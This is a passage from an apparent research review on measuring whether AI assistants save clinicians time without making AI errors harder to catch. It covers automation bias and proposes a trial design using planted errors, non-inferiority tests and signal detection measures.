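Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *The Daily Dose*, surveyed staff at Mayo Clinic who receive a morning email of AI-written patient summaries. Of the 55 who replied, 27% thought it saved them at least ten minutes a day and 22% thought it saved them no time. The researchers estimated the combined saving at about 560 minutes a day, using the midpoint of each answer category. That total is right only if the seven people who chose "more than 20 minutes" save about 46 minutes each. If they saved 20 minutes each,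 the total would be 380 minutes.

Clinicians who used AICare reported a significantly lower mental workload, though they took about as long per case. A hospital might reasonably value that relief, but it should not count it as time saved.

### Drafts that doctors edit and drafts they accept

AI-written replies to patients' messages raise the same problem, because the doctor has to read and correct the draft before any time is saved. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) tried to estimate how much editing such drafts would need. Drawing on 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, they compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages and counted what a clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into the clinician's reply.

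In a test with 300 messages and replies written by paid experts, three small open models did poorly without further training. On average, their drafts contained 26% of what the expert had written, and only 7% of a draft's content matched the expert's reply. The models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with persistent nausea who was taking acid reflux medication. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

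These figures measure differences in content, not time spent. Deleting a paragraph takes a moment, while realizing that a draft should have asked about pregnancy can take much longer. A clinician might also send a good draft that she would have written differently.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) measured what doctors do with such drafts. Nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery in three ways.

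| Method | Average time, all answers | Average time, answers they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 seconds | Not applicable |
| Editing an AI draft | 28 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Telling the AI how to change its draft | 46 seconds | 85 seconds |

The surgeons answered nearly twice as fast when they had a draft to edit as when they wrote the answer themselves, but only because they left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged. When they changed a draft, they took about as long as when they wrote the answer themselves. Judging from the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they accepted unchanged.

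The accepted drafts were often good. Other surgeons in the study rated the answers written with AI as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch, which were much shorter. However, one surgeon accepted a draft that said patients could wash their heads after a week because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks. Doctors in the earlier message simulation also left serious errors in drafts, so a short editing time does not prove that a draft is sound.

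### Time pressure and interruptions

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether time pressure makes doctors check less and accept more wrong advice. Twenty-eight pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from an AI system. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

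To measure reliance, the researchers compared the person's unaided estimate *I*, the AI's estimate *A* and the final estimate *F*:

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and she settles on 30%, her reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. A person who ignores the AI scores 0, and one who adopts its estimate scores 1.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
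|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right judgements changed to wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The fourth row concerns whether a sample contained at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. The countdown made participants rely significantly more on the AI, but they did not abandon correct judgements more often. When they did abandon one, their errors were larger under time pressure, but with 19 such cases in each column and wide variation, that difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the changed judgements may also have been unrelated to the AI, because people's estimates of the same image vary from one occasion to the next.

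The AI reduced pathologists' average error with and without the countdown, but it did not clearly help hurried pathologists on the 25% threshold. Across both conditions, following the AI corrected 29 wrong judgements and made 38 right ones wrong.

Interruptions did not have the expected harmful effect in an older experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system whose safety alerts were sometimes wrong. In simple tasks, incorrect decision support increased the prescribing errors they overlooked by 33.3% without interruptions and by 24.5% with them. They accepted false alarms 65.8% of the time without interruptions and 53.5% with them. The students were already so inclined to follow the system that interruptions could do little to worsen their performance. The alerts were also brief, and interruptions might be more harmful when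 someone is comparing an answer with a long source.

Taking longer does not guarantee better judgement. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants made diagnoses with AI support, and a group with higher stakes took longer. Slower decisions were associated with higher odds of rejecting wrong advice (odds ratio 3.09) but lower odds of accepting right advice (0.58). The association with rejecting wrong advice nearly disappeared in the high-stakes group. Some participants may have spent the extra time examining the advice and others worrying about it.

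A countdown also only roughly reproduces the time pressure of a busy clinic. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of cases. A doctor with 30 patients to see can decide to check one answer carefully and skip the next five. A ten-second limit removes that choice. In an emergency, the doctor may have no time to check at all, which is also why the FDA generally regulates software for urgent decisions as a medical device.

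### Where the saved time goes

A hospital can use any time an assistant saves for longer consultations, more careful checking or more patients. These uses compete, and adding patients can undo the saving. If a manager in the illustrative example assumes that each question now takes 40 seconds and adds patients accordingly, the schedule leaves no time for the 135 seconds of checking.

The time saved may be too small to plan around. The average OpenEvidence user sent 39.5 queries a month by mid-2026. If each query saved 200 seconds, the total would be about two hours and 12 minutes a month. At 41 seconds per query, it would be 27 minutes, or little more than a minute per working day. Neither saving would give most doctors enough time to see another patient each day.

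Tools that take over longer tasks could free more time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, includes a randomised trial of two AI scribes with 238 physicians. Both scribes lowered the physicians' task load, and one cut documentation time by 9.5%. A scribe works on every visit, whereas an assistant saves time only when the doctor has a question.

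An assistant may also lead doctors to ask more questions. *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform* cites a systematic review which estimated that clinicians have between 0.4 and 0.8 questions per patient and leave about two-thirds of them unanswered. At those rates, a doctor who sees 20 patients might have 12 questions. Without an assistant, she would look up four of them at 240 seconds each, which takes 16 minutes. Putting all 12 to an assistant would take about 40 minutes if she checked every answer, at the illustrative rate of 199 seconds per question, and eight minutes if she checked none.

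The assistant saves no time on the eight questions the clinician would otherwise have dropped. Its value on those questions depends on whether an answer, checked or unchecked, is better for the patient than no answer.

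## How to test speed and error detection together

Most of the studies that timed clinicians or planted errors did not report both how long clinicians took and how many errors they caught. To find out whether an assistant saves time without making errors harder to catch, researchers would have to measure speed and error detection in the same clinicians as they answer the same questions.

### Two results from one study

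The study would succeed only if it found both of these results:

- Clinicians reach a final decision sooner with the assistant than with their usual resources.
- Their detection rate is no more than a set margin, such as ten percentage points, below the comparison group's.

Researchers should time each case until the clinician submits a decision. They should report times for the assistant's right and wrong answers separately, because a study with planted errors contains more wrong answers than ordinary use. If clinicians spend 150 seconds on right answers and 300 on wrong ones, the average is 188 seconds when a quarter of the answers are wrong and 165 when a tenth are.

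The detection result needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. Chanda and colleagues used one, with a margin of one percentage point, to check that adding retrieval and citations had not made language models less accurate. GPT-5's accuracy went from 92.7% to 93.0%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.2. GPT-5 passed because the interval excluded a loss of more than one point.

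A result of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence than passing this test. Suppose clinicians catch 60% of errors with usual resources and 54% with the assistant, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −13 points to +1. The difference is not significant, but the assistant fails the test because a loss of 13 points remains plausible. If clinicians caught 58% with the assistant and the interval ran from −9 to +5, the assistant would pass.

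Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, and the choice is a judgement about harm. If a tenth of an assistant's answers are wrong, a drop of ten percentage points in detection means clinicians miss one more error in every 100 answers. At 1.4 million questions a day, the volume OpenEvidence handled in September, that would be 14,000 more missed errors a day. A hospital might tolerate that drop for minor errors but insist on a much smaller margin for errors that could kill.

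Because the assistant must pass both tests, researchers do not need to correct for running two. Detection will usually determine the required study size, since every answer provides a time but only wrong answers provide data on detection.

### Three groups of clinicians

Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to three groups.

| Group | What clinicians can use | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
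| Usual resources | Guidelines, reference works and web search, without AI | The baseline for time and errors |
| Answer alone | The same resources and the assistant's answer, without sources | The effect of the advice itself |
| Answer with evidence | The same resources and the same answer, with its sources | What the displayed evidence adds |

Clinicians who use only their usual resources never see the planted error, but they can make the same mistake unaided. Researchers can therefore count an error as caught in any group if it is absent from the final decision. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* allows a similar comparison. When the AI was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis was 17 percentage points less likely to differ from the AI's if they could see its suggestions. This difference was not statistically significant, but a true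 fall of that size would fail a test with a ten-point margin.

Every clinician could instead work under all three conditions, as Wu and colleagues had them do. This design needs fewer participants, but a doctor who discovers a planted error may read more suspiciously for the rest of the study. Keeping each clinician in one group avoids carrying that suspicion from one condition to another.

Participants also have to read the answers, which some physicians in the trial in Pakistan never did. People who ignore the product make a benefit harder to find in most trials, but in a non-inferiority test they can hide a harm. Wrong advice cannot mislead clinicians who never read it, so the groups look more alike. The simulation should require everyone to open each answer. A later study with optional use should report results for all clinicians assigned to the assistant and, separately, for those who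 used it.

### Varying answers and citations separately

The CORA study did not establish whether convincing citations themselves led physicians to accept wrong answers. A new study could test this by attaching each type of citation to both right and wrong answers. The table applies this design to the question of whether a stent prevents heart attacks in stable angina.

| Answer | Supporting citation | Merely related citation | Contradicting citation |
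|---|---|---|---|
| Right: it does not | The COURAGE trial | A description of how doctors insert stents | An older paper in favour of stenting |
| Wrong: it does | An older paper in favour of stenting | A description of how doctors insert stents | The COURAGE trial |

Each clinician would see one of the six versions. If the wrong answer comes with the COURAGE trial, she can find the error by reading the citation. If it comes with the description, reading will show her only that the source does not support the answer. If it comes with the older paper, the source supports the answer, and she will have to notice the date, look elsewhere or already know that the answer is wrong. Comparing these three cases would show how much of the problem better citations could solve.

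*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this type with AI reviewers. Five language models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, each either right or in breach of exactly one of the customer's requirements. The researchers kept the recommendation and the customer reviews the same, and varied the amount of checking claimed in the explanation and whether each review was labelled with its restaurant, so they could attribute any change in the models' decisions to the presentation.

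### Choosing the errors

The planted errors should include errors of both commission and omission, because clinicians may catch them at very different rates. A review of AI-written clinical notes, *For the record*, finds that omissions may be particularly hard to notice.

AI reviewers have a similar weakness. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test of AI judges on eight types of planted clinical fault. The judges scored higher for wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes (0.83 to 0.93, where higher scores mean better discrimination) than for missing steps and misused evidence (0.45 to 0.74), the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

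Researchers could plant equal numbers of errors of commission and omission, then weight the results to match how often each occurs in real use. If clinicians caught 70% of errors of commission and 30% of omissions, the unweighted detection rate would be 50%. If omissions made up 80% of errors, roughly their share of severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark, the weighted rate would be 38%.

Real mistakes from earlier tests of the assistant would make better test material than invented ones, which may be too obvious. Specialists would have to confirm which answers are right and which are wrong. A list of error types drawn up in advance would help them cover the range of possible errors. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care* (*AIM-HEALTH*), the protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, lists seven types, including factual errors, omissions,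 unsupported content and contradictions.

The study also needs many different errors. In the message simulation described by the PcMED Project, all 20 doctors reviewed the same four flawed drafts, so the result depends heavily on how hard the errors in those drafts were to spot. A hundred questions, each with a right and a wrong version, would be a much better sample. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) recommends testing AI models with matched pairs like these and giving credit only when a model judges both versions correctly. Under that rule, a model that called every note erroneous would score zero despite catching every error. In a study of clinicians, each person should see only one version of a question, because anyone who saw both would notice what had changed.

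When a clinician rejects an answer, the software should ask her what is wrong with it. Otherwise a doctor who distrusts everything will appear to have found every error. Chen and colleagues checked this with AI reviewers, which named the right requirement for 98% of the planted errors they rejected.

### A realistic session and a debriefing

A session might contain 20 questions, which would take a little over an hour if participants checked every answer at the illustrative 199 seconds each. The mix should resemble everyday use, with more questions about treatment than diagnosis and many from outside the participant's specialty. One deadline for the whole session would be more realistic than a countdown for each question, because it lets participants decide which answers are worth checking.

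Researchers should interrupt participants at randomly chosen questions, for example with a call from a nurse about another invented patient, and compare error detection with and without interruptions. AHRQ links automation bias to heavy workloads, so a quiet session would probably make detection look better than it is in practice. The software should also log which sources participants open, to provide some of the missing data on how often clinicians check citations.

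Researchers should tell participants before they consent that some answers may be wrong, as with any assistant, but not how many or which ones. After the session, researchers should ask whether participants suspected planted errors, and only then reveal them, showing each participant every wrong answer she received beside the correct one. Without this debriefing, a doctor who accepted a wrong dose in the study might remember it and prescribe it.

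### Hits, false alarms and d'

To distinguish better discrimination from mere suspicion, researchers need two figures. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong answers that clinicians reject. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right answers that they reject. Signal detection theory combines them in a measure called d' ("d-prime"):

d' = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains the idea behind the formula. Each answer gives the clinician some evidence that something is wrong, and wrong answers give more on average. The amounts of evidence from right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, and d' is the distance between their centres in units of their spread.

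The clinician rejects an answer when the evidence passes her threshold. The position of that threshold is the criterion,

*c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)),

and a lower value means that she rejects answers more readily. The table compares two imaginary interfaces.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| d' | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Criterion | 0.51 | 0.16 |
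| Errors caught in 100 answers, ten of them wrong | 6 | 7 |
| Right answers rejected | 9 | 18 |

Clinicians catch more errors with interface B because they are more suspicious of all answers, but they are worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would need a hit rate of about 76% to match the discrimination (d') measured with interface A.

The size of the difference depends on the assumption of bell curves with equal spread. If researchers subtract false alarms from hits, both interfaces score 50 points. B does not improve discrimination by either measure, but a hospital could still reasonably prefer it. Per 100 answers, B catches one more error but also leads to nine more needless rejections. That is worthwhile if a missed error does more than nine times as much harm as a needless rejection. Researchers should therefore publish the hit and false-alarm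 rates along with d'.

A study that counts only the errors reviewers catch can miss a rise in false alarms. In Chen and colleagues' study, AI reviewers caught at least 99% of errors on average, however detailed the accompanying explanation was. But as the explanations became more detailed, the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on the screen, which made the task much easier than most clinical questions.

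*Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the rates the other way round, with a hit as accepting right advice and a false alarm as accepting wrong advice. This does not change d'. Clinicians using interface A accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so d' is *z*(90%) − *z*(40%), which is also 1.53. However, the paper counts only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, so its rates cannot be compared with rates for all answers.

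Applying roughly the same method to the CORA study gives a d' of about 0.99 when physicians saw no support in the citations and 0.34 when they saw some. When they saw support, physicians may have been worse at telling right advice from wrong, not just more willing to accept either. However, the difference in d' comes from so few decisions that it could be due to chance.

### How many clinicians the study needs

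For a non-inferiority test of two detection rates, the approximate number of wrong answers needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²,

where *p* is the expected detection rate in both groups and *m* is the margin. The value of *z*₁ depends on how much risk of wrongly passing the assistant the researchers accept, and *z*₂ on the study's power, its chance of passing an assistant that truly makes no difference to detection.

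Suppose clinicians catch 60% of errors and the margin is ten percentage points. For a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. The study then needs about 377 wrong answers per group. Halving the margin to five points would raise the number to about 1,507.

The formula treats every decision as independent, but some clinicians are more careful than others, so five decisions by one clinician provide less information than five by different clinicians. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one clinician's results are. If each clinician sees *k* wrong answers, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. With five wrong answers each and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4. The study then needs about 527 wrong answers per group, which requires 106 clinicians per group, or 318 across three groups.

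Earlier trials were much smaller. In *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered a trial with 25 doctors per group and three flawed recommendations for each doctor in the treatment group, which they calculated was enough to detect a difference of eight points in average reasoning scores. On the assumptions used here, a detection study of that size, with 75 wrong answers per group, could rule out only a loss of about 25 points or more.

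Planting errors keeps the study to a manageable size. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, researchers would need about 3,770 answers per group to collect 377 wrong ones, even before allowing for differences between clinicians. Experts would also have to check all 3,770 to find the wrong ones. The best system in the NOHARM benchmark made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases, and at that rate researchers would need 13,000 cases to collect 377 such errors.

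### Suspicion and rare errors

Planting errors can change the behaviour researchers want to measure. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. A doctor who notices two or three bad answers in an hour may start to check everything, while in her normal work she might go days without noticing one.

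Clinicians could catch far fewer errors in everyday use than in a study. Suppose that in the study they reject 60% of the assistant's wrong answers (the hit rate) and 10% of its right ones (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d' of 1.53. In everyday use they trust the assistant more and reject only 2% of its right answers. If they can still tell right answers from wrong ones equally well, so that d' is unchanged, their hit rate falls to about 30% because they need much stronger evidence before rejecting an answer.

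The best response is to plant fewer errors and recruit more clinicians. The table is based on 20 questions per clinician and the same figures as before.

| Wrong answers among the 20 | Error rate | Clinicians needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 72 |
| 5 | 25% | 106 |
| 2 | 10% | 208 |
| 1 | 5% | 377 |

Seeding errors in 10% of answers instead of 25% would about double the number of clinicians needed, which is expensive but feasible for a product with hundreds of thousands of users. Researchers could also start with a run of right answers to build trust, as in the mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviewed. Better still, they could randomly assign clinicians to different error rates. If detection were clearly lower at 10% than at 25%, they would know that studies with many seeded errors overestimate detection.

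### From simulation to real patients

Doctors in a simulation may check the assistant's advice less than they would in practice, because no patient can be hurt, or more, because they know that researchers are watching. A simulation can't show which is true, and planting dangerous errors in advice about real patients would be unethical. Researchers could get closer to practice by mixing questions about invented patients into an ordinary working day, with the clinicians' consent.

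The remaining evidence has to come in stages. In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) describe a system for an early stage, used at Johns Hopkins to try out AI on real patient messages without connecting it to live records. They ran 6,941 messages from 497 patients through the system to show that it worked, and left tests of accuracy and workload for later.

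A silent trial, or shadow deployment, would come next. It would measure how often the assistant is wrong on questions from current practice, without showing clinicians its answers. Researchers can combine that error rate with the detection rate from the simulation. If the assistant is wrong 8% of the time and clinicians catch 55% of errors, they should miss about 3.6 errors per 100 answers.

A staged rollout could test that prediction. Clinics would receive the assistant in random order, so researchers could compare those that have it with those still waiting. Reviewers would check a random sample of encounters for wrong answers that clinicians had acted on. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, calls acting on a wrong answer "unsafe agreement" and lists it among the outcomes to measure. It also recommends evaluation in stages.

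At the 7.8% rate of harmful advice in the Kenyan safety review, the reviewers would need to read about 4,800 encounters to find 377 examples. Continued monitoring after the rollout could collect these cases over months, and would also show whether clinicians become less careful as they get used to the assistant.

### Models that change during a study

A trial can take a year, and suppliers may replace a model several times in that period. This is a minor problem for the simulation, because researchers can generate, check and store all the answers beforehand, so that every participant sees the same text.

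In live use, the hospital can ask the supplier to keep one version of the model available and can log the version with every answer. Gleason and colleagues fixed the exact version of their model, GPT-4.1, and tracked the versions of their prompts. If the supplier withdraws the model, researchers should repeat the silent trial with its replacement. They should also repeat part of the simulation, since a more accurate assistant may make clinicians less watchful.

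A published detection rate will usually describe a model that is no longer the newest. Comparing answers shown alone with answers shown alongside evidence may stay useful for longer, because the result depends less on the model and more on how people read. Only repeated studies could confirm this.

### Usability standards

Medical device makers already have to consider users' mistakes. The main international standards are IEC 62366-1, on usability engineering, and ISO 14971, on risk management. *Operational Validity in Decentralized Molecular Point-of-Care Diagnostics* explains that regulators treat human error as a foreseeable risk, which makers should reduce through design without relying on users to be careful. A clinician accepting a wrong dose from an AI assistant would be a foreseeable error.

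*Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* describes a usability process in which makers first describe the users and the intended use. They then identify likely errors and compare the risks with limits set in advance. During development, they run small tests, called formative evaluations, to improve the design. A summative evaluation then checks whether people can use the finished product safely. The study proposed here could serve as a summative evaluation, with the detection margin as one of the limits set in advance.

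An ordinary summative test would be too small to measure error detection precisely. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* reports on 22 intensive-care nurses who used such a system in a simulated ward. They completed 90% of tasks, but only 45% of the nurses could set the severity limit, because the button was hard to see. Twenty-two people are enough to reveal that kind of problem. But if each of them saw one wrong answer and 60% caught it, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from roughly 40% to 80%.

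Usability tests may also include no wrong advice. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* states that its test did not capture how users respond to incorrect recommendations or how their reliance changes over time. The FDA's proposed competency-based approach would give makers a reason to test this, because it covers whether output encourages automation bias.

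### Reporting guidelines

Two guidelines cover what researchers should report about the later stages. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents one of them, DECIDE-AI, which was developed with 151 experts. It is for small studies in which AI first affects the care of real patients. Its 27 items include usability and learning curves, which track how users' performance changes with experience. It treats clinicians as well as patients as study participants, because clinicians' experience can change how well the software works.

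The experts disagreed about changing an AI system during a study. Vasey and colleagues conclude that changes can be useful at the early stage if researchers make them safely and report them, so that a fixed version can go into a later comparative trial. They left out users' trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. A detection rate avoids this problem because it measures what users do.

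*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Under the guideline, researchers should state which version of the AI they used and whether it changed, explain how its output contributed to decisions, and describe any analysis of its errors. The guideline does not cover systems that keep learning during use.

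Few trials of generative AI follow the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline closely. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 trial reports published up to April 2026. Of these, 23.0% fully reported the version of the AI, and 36.5% fully reported the analysis of errors. Only nine cited CONSORT-AI. The reviewers counted an item as reported only if the paper met every requirement under it, so some of the remaining reports gave part of the information.

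Ko and colleagues argue for an extension to cover details that matter for language models, such as the developer's hidden instructions and the model's settings. The extension should also cover hit rates and false-alarm rates, because researchers can satisfy the existing item on AI errors without reporting how many of those errors clinicians caught.
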